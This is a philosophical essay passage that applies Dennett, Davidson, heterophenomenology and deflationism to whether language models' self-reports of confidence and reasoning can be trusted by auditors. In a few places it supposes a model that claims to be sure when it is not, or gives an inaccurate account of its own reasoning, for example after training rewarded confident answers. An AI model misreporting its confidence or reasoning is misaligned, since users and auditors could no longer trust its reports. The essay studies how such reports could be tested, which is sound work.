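A thermostat is a harder case, because treating it as wanting a warm room helps a little in predicting its behaviour. Dennett accepted it as a minimal believer and argued that it differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is enormous. The thermostat's internal state is about temperature only because someone has connected it to a heat sensor and a boiler. With other connections, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography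 and the job of buying its own fuel, it would work in fewer other settings, so its states have a more specific content. So although Dennett's test concerns behaviour, he thought only a system with a rich internal organisation could do well on it.

### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real or convenient fictions, and starts with a simpler case. He used a program to print frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that the rows together formed five black bars. The program also added random errors, from 1 percent of the dots in one frame up to 50 percent in another. The bars are obvious at 1 percent and invisible at 50 percent, where each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

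To decide whether the pattern of bars is real, Dennett borrowed an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nobody could describe it more briefly than by listing it. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. He counts a pattern as real if the data has a description shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

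To see how this works, suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule for the bars and 10 bits to state how many dots break it. Naming one wrong dot takes another 10 bits, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 positions. For a frame with nine wrong dots, the rule plus a list of errors takes 50 + 10 + (9 × 10) = 150 bits, a sixth of the length of the bit map. With 90 wrong dots, the same method takes 960 bits, which is worse than the bit map. But there is a more efficient way to record the errors. Sender and receiver can agree in advance to number every possible way of choosing k wrong dots out of 900, and the sender then transmits only the number. This takes about

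$$\log_2 \binom{900}{k}$$

bits, or 418 when k is 90.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Rule plus list of errors | Rule plus numbered errors | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 960 bits | 478 bits | 900 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,310 bits | 786 bits | 900 bits |
| 33% | 297 | 3,030 bits | 879 bits | 900 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

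With the better method, the bars count as a real pattern at every noise level except 50 percent. At 33 percent the saving is only 21 bits, and it would disappear if the rule took 75 bits to state. So whether a faint pattern counts as real can depend on the language used to describe it. The same dependence was a problem for measuring the simplicity of planners and rewards.

According to Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that they will duck if you assume that they can see it and don't want to get hurt. Tracing light into the eye and signals through the nerves would be a hopeless way to predict this. The description in terms of beliefs and desires has exceptions, because people forget things and make mistakes, but we accept them because it is so much shorter.

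### Two interpreters, different errors

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on what the next dot will be. Jones relies on the plain bars and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise and loses only 5 percent, but his calculations are slow. If Brown said his pattern was the real one, Jones could reply that he is getting just as rich because he can place many more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real, and that choosing between them meant trading accuracy against effort.

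Dennett then imagined Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but their predictions sometimes differ. In one case, Brown correctly predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones does not. Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If each is right about as often as the other, and neither can find a way to improve, there may be no further fact about whose account describes her real beliefs. Examining Ella's brain just beforehand would have favoured Brown's prediction, but Dennett regarded this as a move to the design or physical stance, and both men had agreed to ignore such details to make prediction easier.

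This goes further than Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius, because Jones and Brown sometimes bet against each other, whereas switching temperature scales never changes a prediction.

An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if its defenders have to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. Dennett also expected serious ties to be very rare for human beings. He compared the interpreter to a codebreaker: the more coded text there is, the less likely the codebreaker is to find two unrelated solutions. His argument shows that ties are possible, but Jones, Brown and Ella are imaginary, and he didn't offer a real case.

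### Does belief depend on the observer?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Robert Nozick objected that Martians might know enough physics to predict everything we do from the motions of our particles, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. It would then seem that we have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, and so that having beliefs is not an objective fact about us.

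Dennett answered that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not whether it works. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. They can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they have missed something real unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

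Dennett made the same point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. Nothing in the grid is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule can predict its next state perfectly. Yet someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can guess the next move without calculating hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett contrasted this with astrology, noting that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers find.

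This is a good but partial answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. Whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data, and the Martians' skill at physics does not change it. But Dennett accepts that when two patterns do equally well, the choice between them is up to the observer. So it may be an objective fact that Ella has beliefs, but not that she has one particular belief rather than its rival.

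Dennett's statements on realism also vary. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus among interpretationists that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the 1991 account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can do the interpreting. An interpretation that needed a long list of special cases would score badly.

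### Same behaviour, different insides

A second objection is that two systems could behave alike even though only one of them thinks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each further remark, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

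Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is a capacity for sensible conversation, but his example also causes trouble for Dennett. Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires would predict the machine's replies about as well as they predict hers. They would also compress a transcript of its replies just as much, so Dennett's 1991 account does not solve the problem.

Dennett accepted that different mechanisms could support the same beliefs. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises his example, in which Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but behaves the same way. All three are the same intentional system. Block agreed that intelligent beings could differ greatly inside. He claimed only that some mechanisms, such as looking up every answer, are too simple to count as intelligent.

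An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2015), in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, argues that no memorising machine could pass such a test. Block answers this objection by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its internal processes, shows it to be unintelligent.

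In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by suggesting an added condition, that an intelligent system must produce sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. The work must not multiply with each further step of the conversation. Block replied that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so accepting it concedes his point. That seems right. Dennett can still say behaviour is good evidence of what happens inside, since a real system that copes with endless new situations can't be looking up all its answers.

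This defence is much weaker for self-reports, because a table of confidence phrases could be small, while a table of every conversation is impossible. A system could sort questions into a thousand topics and attach a stored percentage to each. On ordinary questions, its statements of confidence might look much like those of a system that had assessed its own answers. So it is a realistic possibility that a system could say "I am 80 percent sure" by looking the figure up in a table, much as Block's machine looks up its replies.

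### What the stance tells us about "80 percent sure"

Dennett treats a self-report as one more piece of behaviour. His 1971 paper gives the example of a man standing under a tree. We can infer from this that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry. If we ask him, his answer is evidence only if we assume he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett still thought that people's statements about their beliefs are generally reliable, because evolution would not have favoured a capacity for communication that mostly misled. (He later developed a method for studying such statements, called heterophenomenology.) An auditor of language models can't rely on this evolutionary argument, because models did not acquire language through that kind of evolution.

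Dennett says that when someone challenges a person's claim to believe something, the person has to point to other things they do. We can ask the same of a model that says "I am 80 percent sure". If we ascribe confidence to it only because it produced that sentence, we are treating it like the lectern. The ascription becomes useful if it predicts other behavior, such as whether the model looks the answer up when it has a search tool, or how readily it backs down when a user disagrees. If these behaviors vary with the stated number from one answer to the next, even within a topic, that counts against both the hedge reading and the small table.

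A similar test applies to states inside the model. In 1971 Dennett considered a theory of someone's neurology that could predict which sentences they would agree to. Such a theory might have identified the person's beliefs or only "assent-inducers", depending on how consistent, reasonable and true the sentences were. Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's stated confidence by transplanting activations. By Dennett's standard, the case for calling a stored state confidence is weak if the state affects only the number in a report. The case would be stronger if the state also affected what the model checks and when it declines to answer.

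The figure of 80 percent may also be too precise. Dennett imagines someone who asks for baked beans and gets the reply "Yes sir. How many?" People often have to state a belief or desire more exactly than they had it in mind, and a prompt that requires a percentage may make a model do the same. Once people have stated an exact wish, they also have a reason to stick to it. Once a model has written "80 percent", that figure is part of the text it works from, so later answers that agree with it are weak evidence of the model's state before it answered.

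The intentional stance may not settle what a model's confidence is about. Suppose a model ends each of 256 answers with either "I am sure" or "I am not sure". It takes 256 bits to record which it said each time. Brown and Jones both know which answers are right and which the model would repeat if asked again. On 232 questions, the answer is either both right and repeatable or neither, and the model says it is sure when it is both and not sure when it is neither. On the other 24, the answer is wrong but the model would reliably repeat it, and it says it is sure on 12 of them.

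Brown takes "I am sure" to mean that the answer is right, so he counts the 12 wrong answers the model was sure about as errors. Jones takes it to mean that the model would give the same answer again, so he counts the other 12 as errors. If the rule takes 50 bits, the number of exceptions takes 8, and each exception takes 8, both descriptions come to 154 bits. Both interpreters find an error rate of 12 in 256, but Brown concludes that the model is overconfident and Jones that it is underconfident. The model's other behaviour might favour one of them, but Dennett's account does not guarantee that it will.

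A third interpreter could give a shorter description than either of these by stating a rule for the 232 questions and using one bit for each of the remaining 24 to record what the model said. Even if her rule took 80 bits, the total would be 104. Her description does not specify whether "I am sure" is about being right or about repeating the answer, so the shortest description of the model's behaviour leaves the truth condition of its self-report open.

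## Why speakers are trusted about their own minds, from 1984

When a woman says "I believe it will rain", her listeners rarely ask how she knows that she believes it. If she says her brother believes it, they might. Dennett thought people's statements about their own beliefs are generally reliable because of how communication evolved. In "First Person Authority" (1984), the first essay in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson argued that the nature of interpretation gives us a reason to trust such statements. If his reason applies to any speaker an interpreter can understand, it might apply to a language model, and an auditor could then presume the model's self-reports are true before running any test.

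### Davidson's argument

Davidson wanted to explain why we presume that people are right when they ascribe a current belief, desire or intention to themselves, but not when they ascribe one to somebody else. He thought earlier philosophers had only restated this difference or denied it. Saying that people look inward doesn't explain why they should see better into their own minds than into other people's. Wittgenstein had observed that people ascribe beliefs to themselves without evidence, but claims made without evidence are not generally more reliable than claims made with it. Gilbert Ryle held that people simply have more chances to observe themselves than others do, but Davidson thought the difference obviously goes deeper. A. J. Ayer compared people who report their own states to eyewitnesses. Davidson replied that an eyewitness with poor sight loses credibility, but people keep a special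 claim to be right about their own attitudes even after a mistake.

His own explanation uses the sentence "Wagner died happy". Suppose Ann says this to Ben. Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, fills in the steps that Davidson left unstated, and the argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Ann and Ben both know that Ann holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" true.
2. They both know that anyone who holds a sentence true, and knows what it means, believes what it expresses.
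3. So anyone who also knows what Ann means by the sentence can work out what she believes.
4. There is a presumption that Ann knows what she means by it, and no such presumption about Ben.
5. So there is a presumption that Ann can tell what she believes, and no such presumption about Ben.

To cover all of Ann's beliefs, Ludwig adds that each one is expressed by a sentence she holds true, and that she knows which sentences these are.

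The argument depends mostly on step 4. Davidson defends it with another case of radical interpretation, in which two people with unrelated languages must learn to communicate without help. The hearer may always misread the speaker. The speaker can do no better than use a limited stock of sounds consistently, for things she thinks the hearer will notice. Nobody else is listening to this "language", so there is no standard of correct use for her to violate. The hearer can interpret her only if he finds a pattern in her sounds, and if he does, her words generally mean what she intends. So he has to presume that she usually knows what she means. Davidson didn't think this made her infallible, because people deceive themselves and sometimes fail to make themselves understood.

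Davidson also remarked that if Ann tries to say when her sentence "Wagner died happy" is true, she can do no better than use the sentence again and say that it is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Ben can't be sure that the same formula will work for him, since he may use one of the words differently. Many commentators have taken this to be the whole explanation of why speakers are trusted about their own minds. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* argues that it can't be, because someone who speaks no Spanish can truthfully say "I mean está lloviendo by 'Está lloviendo'" without knowing that the sentence is about rain. A language model can write a statement of this form for any sentence, so writing one is no evidence that it knows what the sentence means.

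### What the argument leaves unexplained

Ludwig tests the argument with twins who grew up together and use words almost identically. Each knows what the other's words mean nearly as well as he knows what his own mean. If knowledge of meaning were the source of authority, each should know the other's thoughts nearly as well as his own. But each twin leaves most of his thoughts unspoken, and when he does speak, his brother still has to judge whether he is sincere. Fricke, in *Davidson y la autoridad de la primera persona*, similarly objects that Davidson explains only the part of authority that comes from people speaking slightly different languages, and adds that getting one's words right is not the same as knowing what they mean.

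Ludwig also suspects that Davidson's account is circular. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker applies her words intending to say what she believes, and this seems to presuppose that she already knows what she believes. McCullagh (2002), in *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority*, has nearly the opposite complaint, that on Davidson's account no ordinary speaker could fail to know her own mind, though we sometimes say, apparently truly, that people do fail.

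Several of these objections are weaker if Davidson was explaining only why hearers should trust speakers. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, separates authority, which is the deference that hearers owe to people's statements about their present states of mind, from self-knowledge. Self-knowledge is privileged if it is unusually secure, and peculiar if the person gets it in a way that nobody else can. In 1984 Davidson asked about authority, as a presumption in favour of what speakers say, but in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) he set out to defend a claim about self-knowledge, that people usually know what they think without needing evidence. Interpreters might have to presume that a speaker is right even if nobody can explain how she manages to be, just as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent without knowing what the defendant did.

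Barz (2018), in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, argues that no version of the presumption that speakers are right about their own minds is both interesting and true. On one reading, we may believe what people say about their own minds unless we have some reason for doubt, but the same is true of what they say about other people's minds. On another, nobody could reasonably doubt what a sincere speaker says about her own mind if she understands her words. Barz's counterexample is an initiation trick in which the victim expects a red-hot poker and the tormentors press an ice cube against her stomach. She shouts that she is in pain, and they have good reason to doubt it.

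In *There's Something About Authority*, Doyle (2021) proposes a version meant to avoid both problems. When people report a current conscious state, we should presume they are right unless we can explain what caused their error. The tormentors can do this because they know what the victim was expecting. Doyle's rule concerns conscious states, and it is an open question whether language models have any. If an auditor applied it to models anyway, the presumption would be fairly easy to defeat. For example, if a developer's raters preferred confident answers and posttraining rewarded the model for giving them, that would explain why the model says it is sure when it is not.

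### Three kinds of self-report

Davidson's argument helps more with some of a language model's reports than with others. The easiest case is a plain belief, such as "I believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the model uses "capital" and "Australia" consistently, and relies on Canberra being the capital when it plans a trip or corrects a user, an interpreter has good reason to say it holds the sentence true and means what we mean by it, and the report is then true. The interpreter still has to rule out cases where the model is speaking as a character in a story, because it may not believe what the character says.

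"I am 80 percent sure" is a harder case because it reports how firmly the speaker holds a sentence true. In step 1 of his argument, Davidson assumes that both Ann and Ben know whether Ann holds the sentence true. He admitted that Ann must be better placed than Ben to know this too, but he set the difference aside to avoid assuming what he was trying to explain. So his argument gives no reason to trust reports about degrees of confidence, even from humans.

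"I did not use the hint" is a claim about what caused an answer. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which someone claims to have noticed that a house is on fire. The speaker has special authority about whether she believes there is a fire, but not about whether there is one. Davidson says only that responsibility is "mixed and complex" when it comes to how the fire caused the belief. An auditor who cites Davidson as a reason to trust a model's account of its own reasoning therefore goes beyond what he claimed.

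Another difficulty affects all three reports. Davidson's lone speaker cannot misuse her words because nobody else uses them, but a model shares its words with many other speakers. Suppose a model says "I am sure" whenever it would repeat its answer if asked again. An interpreter who treats it like the lone speaker will conclude that "sure" is its word for this, and that its reports are true. Users will still take "sure" in the ordinary sense, so even true reports can mislead them. If the interpreter holds the model to the ordinary meaning, the reports are worth having, but only a test can show whether they are true.

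Davidson's theory of meaning gives some support to the ordinary reading. Its axioms are about words, not whole sentences, so it should use one axiom for "is sure" in both "I am sure" and "she is sure". If a model applies "sure" to other people as we do, giving the word a private meaning in the model's reports about itself makes the theory more complicated. But Davidson saw that we have to explain why a word is not ambiguous when speakers apply it to others on the evidence of behaviour and to themselves on no evidence. He thought his account of interpretation explained this for human speakers, but it is much less clear that there is an explanation for a model.

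### Treating reports as a text

Dennett's heterophenomenology is a method for studying what people say about their experience without first deciding whether to believe them. The name means the study of someone else's experience. Dennett (2003) presents it as a conservative extension of ordinary experimental science. The experimenter records what a subject says, interprets the recording as a text on the assumption that she means what she says, and then treats the text rather like a novel. The subject has the last word on how things seem to her, just as Arthur Conan Doyle has the last word on where Sherlock Holmes lives. What is happening in her brain and what caused her to say what she did are questions for further research. Zahavi, in *Killing The Straw Man*, explains that the data are the reports themselves, and that the method is neutral about whether the conscious states they describe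 exist.

One of Barz's examples suits the method well. Most people would say they see colour right to the edge of their visual field. But if they look straight ahead while someone slowly brings a playing card round from behind them, they can't name its colour until it is surprisingly close to the centre. A heterophenomenologist records that the whole field seems coloured to them, which is a fact about them that still needs explaining after the experiment shows they see much less colour than they thought.

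Several critics think that Dennett's method treats experience too lightly. Vallor (2008), in *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science*, calls it incoherent because a science of consciousness would owe its authority to the evidence that Dennett treats as fiction. *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* argues that experimenters' reports about other people rest first on their own experiences, which they can describe just as their subjects do. These objections have less force for language models. We know from our own case that people have experiences, but we have no comparable starting point for models, so neutrality seems reasonable. *A Note on Heterophenomenology* objects that what we extract from a report should depend on all the evidence, including behaviour and neurology. This objection applies at least as well to models as to people, since a researcher who already has a model's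 activations would gain nothing by ignoring them while interpreting its words.

Heterophenomenology also has a more basic limitation for an audit, which is that it lets the researcher postpone deciding whether a report is true but not what it says. A researcher who writes that the model seems to itself to be 80 percent sure has already chosen a reading of "80 percent sure", and choosing one was the original problem. The phrase "seems to itself" also implies that there is someone to whom things seem. We can describe how things seem to a character in a novel without supposing that the character exists, and a cautious researcher would read a model's self-reports the same way.

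In 1994 Dennett was working with a team led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein on Cog, a humanoid robot that was to learn as an infant does, by handling things and dealing with people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had claimed that people would have to be ready to accept a truly conscious robot's word about its own internal states, and Dennett thought this was quite likely to happen with Cog. The team could record everything in Cog's 64 processors, but he expected the recordings to be almost as hard to interpret as brain scans. Because Cog would keep redesigning itself, its builders would also lose the authority that makers usually have about what their machine is doing. He predicted that if Cog ever held robust conversations in something like a natural language, it would rival its own monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and why.

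People who study language models are in much the same position. They can record everything but have trouble understanding the recordings. Language models also meet the condition in Dennett's prediction, since they hold robust conversations. But Cog was supposed to acquire language while living with its own body, with sensors that raised an alarm when it bumped its elbows. Its words for its own states would have developed alongside those states, whereas a language model gets its words from text. Some small models are also not yet as reliable as their monitors about their own confidence. Yax and colleagues could read a model's accuracy in arithmetic almost perfectly from its activations, while other models of similar size state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

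### Showing a state instead of describing it

Davidson and Dennett both treat "I am in pain" as a statement that may be true or false. Expressivists, following Wittgenstein, think it is more like a groan. Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, defends the view that sincere statements of this kind express the states they ascribe. Nobody asks a groaning man for his evidence, and on this view it is equally inappropriate to ask someone how she knows that she is in pain or that she believes it will rain. She need not have examined her mind or formed any belief about it.

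The boldest form of expressivism implies that "I am in pain" is neither true nor false, like a groan, which can be faked but not mistaken. This is hard to accept, because "I am in pain" seems to state the same fact as "She is in pain", said of the same person. People also say "If I am in pain tonight, I will take a tablet" when nothing hurts, so the words "I am in pain" don't express pain there. Dorit Bar-On's version, which Barz describes and Winokur defends in a similar form, avoids the problem by distinguishing the act of speaking from the sentence. The act expresses the speaker's pain, as a groan does, while the sentence means that she is in pain and is true if she is.

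On Bar-On's version, a self-ascription must be true if the state it names produces it, so a sincere error can occur only when something else produces the words. The victim of the ice cube, for example, may shout "I am in pain" out of fear. Blackwood reports a challenge from Paul Boghossian, who could see no convincing way to explain such failures except that the speaker lacked good evidence. The expressivist can answer that these are failures of expression, not of evidence, but this leaves open how a hearer can tell what caused the words.

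Under expressivism, a language model would not need to observe itself or have beliefs about itself for its self-reports to be trusted. "I am not sure" would deserve trust if uncertainty in the network produced the words, much as pain produces a groan. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, transplanted activations lowered a model's stated confidence. This is the kind of evidence an expressivist should want, because it shows that a stored state helps produce the words. But an expressivist would also need to know that this state is confidence and not, say, familiarity with the topic.

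Human expression also has a history that models lack. Children cry before they can talk, and according to Wittgenstein they learn to say "it hurts" in place of crying, so the words inherit the cry's connection with pain. A language model had no cry for its words to replace. It was trained on many descriptions of other people's pain, and it could write "I am in pain" without being in any state that the words express.

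### Self-descriptions learned from other people

The sceptical case begins with this difference. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) warns against taking apparent self-awareness at face value in systems that have vast memories and were trained on a large share of everything people have written. In pretraining, a network that predicts the next words of a forum post should predict "I'm not sure" when the writer was unsure, whatever the network itself could have answered. If it substituted its own state for the writer's, its predictions would get worse. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that there may be no way to get introspective results from statistical patterns in text. A reader commenting on that essay goes further and expects that when a network reaches human-like results by different means, its self-descriptions would tend to hide the difference. A network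 that multiplied numbers by some unusual method might still say that it had carried the one, because that is what people say. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) likewise denies that a model's account of how it wrote a "creative" piece is a valid example of introspection.

Posttraining adds self-descriptions that developers have chosen. Some of these are true, such as "I am a language model", but when we believe them we are trusting the developer, much as we trust the laboratory when someone reads their blood type from a card. This works for permanent facts but not for how sure a model is of its latest answer, because a stock phrase stays the same from one answer to the next.

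In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue for the other side, that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and could introspect better than people. They reject five objections, and what researchers know about the networks suggests a possible reply to each.

| Objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge | The route could run through activations, which later words can draw on |
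| A model's knowledge is static, but mental states change | The weights stay fixed in a conversation, but the activations change with every token |
| Reinforcement learning distorts self-reports | It can also improve them, if developers reward reports that match the facts |
| Models deny having inner experience | Anyone who cites the denial as evidence is trusting a self-report |
| Models only mimic language | The way a network learned to produce a sentence does not settle what produces it now |

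These replies show only that introspection in a language model is possible. The reply about reinforcement learning is the most useful, because it suggests how a model's use of a word learned from other people could come to depend on the model's own state. A parent who sees a child rubbing her eyes says "you're tired", and the child learns to use the word for what she feels. Similarly, training that rewards a model for stating high confidence only when it is likely to be right corrects the model's words against facts about the model, which pretraining on other people's text does not do.

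Cappelen and Dever's boldest suggestion is that models may develop a better theory of mind than ours and so become more reliable introspectors. A better theory could make a model's self-reports more accurate, but it would not give the model special authority about itself. A model that applied a general theory of mind to itself would be doing what Ryle thought everyone does, and another model with the same theory and the same transcript could do it equally well. The first model's reports would deserve the kind of trust we give an expert's opinion. Experimenters have since tested for special authority by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can.

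Blackwood also describes, and rejects, Tyler Burge's view that critical reasoners must generally be right about their own beliefs, since otherwise reviewing those beliefs would not improve their reasoning. Some language models write out long chains of reasoning, remark that they are unsure of a step, and go back to it. If they find more errors this way than they would by rechecking steps at random, the remarks must carry some information about where the errors are. The reader who commented on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* also points out that such a model might have become better at noticing its own confusion, or only at judging where a human would be confused. To tell these apart, a researcher would need problems that are easy for people and hard for the model, or the reverse.

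Davidson would probably not have ruled out that a machine could have thoughts to report. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of himself, which he called Swampman. The copy would go home and seem to write philosophy, but Davidson held that it would mean nothing by its words, because it had not learned them in a context that could give them meaning. He added in a note that an artificial object could come to think once it had a suitable causal history. A language model does have a history with the word "sure", but for most of that history the word described people rather than the model. This weakens any presumption that the model's reports of being sure are true, even if we have no trouble understanding them.

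In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman argues that we take human introspection for granted, but a model unable to introspect would be unlikely to tell us so, because sentences like "I can't access my internal states" are probably rare in its training data. Ackerman therefore tests models as psychologists test animals, with tasks that require them to turn an internal state into an arbitrary action. For example, a researcher might let a model pass on any question for a small penalty and see whether it passes on the ones it would have got wrong. Stock phrases wouldn't help the model in such a test, though it could still do well by recognising which questions people find difficult.

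## Deflationary theories of truth and meaning, from the 1980s

Davidson explained what sentences mean by saying when they are true, and he took the notion of truth for granted. From the 1980s, the philosophers Hartry Field and Paul Horwich argued that truth cannot explain meaning, because "true" is a useful word but does not stand for a substantive relation between sentences and the world. Deflationism about content takes the same view of "means" and "is about".

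### What the word "true" adds

Deflationists start from a schema:

$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

If we put "Snow is white" in place of p in the schema "'p' is true if and only if p", we get "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", which hardly anyone disputes. Traditional theories try to explain why such sentences hold by identifying what truth consists in, for example correspondence to the facts. Deflationists hold that there is nothing more to the notion of truth than this schema.

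The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates this with two true statements. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of the country's political history, and the earth revolves around the sun because of the physics of the solar system. No common reason explains why both statements are true, whereas shared descent explains why two mammals are both mammals.

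We still need the word "true" because it lets us generalise. Devitt (1990) points out in *Transcendentalism about Content* that someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says can agree with it by saying "Goldbach's conjecture is true". An auditor who writes "Every self-report the model made today was true" is abbreviating a long list: if the model said it did not use the hint, it did not use the hint; if it said it was unsure, it was unsure; and so on. The auditor is not claiming that the reports share some further property.

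The schema only works for sentences that already have a meaning. If "white" meant green, "Snow is white" would be false even though snow is white. Field therefore applied the schema to sentences as the speaker understands them, so it cannot be used to work out what an unfamiliar string of symbols means.

Field thought the most serious worry about deflationism was that truth conditions seem to explain why people succeed. Suppose Mary believes that a party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, goes there and finds it. It seems that she succeeded because her belief was true. A deflationist can instead say that she succeeded because she believed the party was at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it was. But people with true beliefs also tend to get what they want, and the deflationist has to say that "true" in this generalisation only lets us state endless separate cases like Mary's at once. Some critics reply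 that appearing in a causal generalisation is no different from explaining something. For example, we take the fact that metal objects conduct electricity to show that being metal explains why they do. *Against Disquotation* raises a related difficulty about explaining why people fail when their beliefs are false. The deflationist's answer works well for single cases, but philosophers still dispute whether it works for the generalisation.

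### Field on meaning as translation

McGee, in *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, describes Field as allowing two conceptions of truth, each useful for some purposes. One is disquotational, on which calling a sentence true just removes the quotation marks. The other is a correspondence conception, on which a sentence's truth conditions result from how speakers use their language. In "The Deflationary Conception of Truth" (1986), Field still thought some purposes required the correspondence conception. By "Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content" (1994), he was more committed to deflationism and treated it as the starting point, to be given up only if truth conditions turned out to be central to explaining meaning or content.

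Disquotational truth applies only to sentences one understands. For someone who knows no Polish, "'Śnieg jest biały' is true" is no clearer than "Śnieg jest biały". Field therefore added an extended notion of truth, on which a foreign sentence is true if a good translation of it into one's own language is true. He could follow Quine in judging translation manuals by practical standards, so a sentence may have several acceptable translations and no single correct one.

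Field treated meaning the same way. Raimondi (2020), in *Against the Quotational Theory of Meaning Ascriptions*, explains that on this account "'Bruder' means brother" is short for "'Bruder' means the same as 'brother'". Raimondi rejects the account. One objection to it is that a person who speaks neither German nor English could learn that the two words mean the same without learning what either means. A defender can reply that the person making the statement does understand "brother", because it is a word of their own language.

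*Egocentric Content (2017)* uses this approach to explain why it is almost impossible to overturn the statement "'dogs' as I use it means dogs". The paper also finds it unsurprising that the content of other people's statements is indeterminate when their theories differ radically from ours, since our language may have no sentence that matches theirs well. Language models are an odd case because they write in our words and repeat our theories, which makes their sentences look easy to translate, but the states behind a word such as "sure" might be unlike anything we use the word for.

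Words such as "that" and "I" cause trouble for Field's approach. In an example from *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence*, Maria gestures towards the bar of a crowded restaurant and says, "That woman is a great musician." To translate her remark, someone has to repeat it while indicating the right woman, Yoko Miwa. Miwa is the right woman because Maria was talking about her. But talking about someone looks like referring to her, and the deflationist was trying to explain reference through translation. The deflationist cannot appeal to pointing instead, because people can refer to someone without pointing.

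The same difficulty arises for a model's "I", which could refer to the network, the conversation or the assistant character. But the objection seems weaker here. Maria plainly had one woman in mind, whereas a translator of the model's report might choose the network for one purpose and the character for another without missing any fact about whom the model meant.

### Horwich on meaning as use

Deflationists need an account of meaning that does not rely on truth conditions. If we explain the truth of a sentence by saying what it means, we can't also explain what it means by saying when it is true. Horwich says that doing both would be like having "a single equation and two unknowns". In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) says that minimalism, his own version of deflationism, requires a use theory of meaning.

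On Paul Horwich's theory, a word's meaning comes from a basic regularity in how people use it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reflections on Meaning* describes this regularity as a law that speakers regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. "Bachelor", for instance, means what it does because people accept "The bachelors are the unmarried men". This regularity is supposed to explain the rest of their use of the word, such as why they conclude that a bachelor has no wife. One can state the regularity by saying which sentences people accept and when, without mentioning what the sentences are about.

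We could invent a similar law for "sure": people accept "I am sure that p" when they are ready to rely on p without checking. The law might explain why they are surprised if p turns out false, and why they take back "I am sure" when they see strong evidence against p.

*Horwich on Meaning and Use* objects that these basic regularities will not explain how people use words. If so, the theory has no way to pick out one regularity as the meaning. But if one regularity does explain the others, which one does so is a matter of fact, and Horwich's view leaves less for the translator to decide than Field's.

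### Accepting content without a substantive relation

Deflationism is easy to confuse with views that deny content altogether. Suppose someone says, "Ann believes that it will rain."

| View | Is the statement true? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | No | Nothing has content, so there are no beliefs |
| Fictionalism | Not literally, but it is worth saying | Talk of beliefs is a useful pretence |
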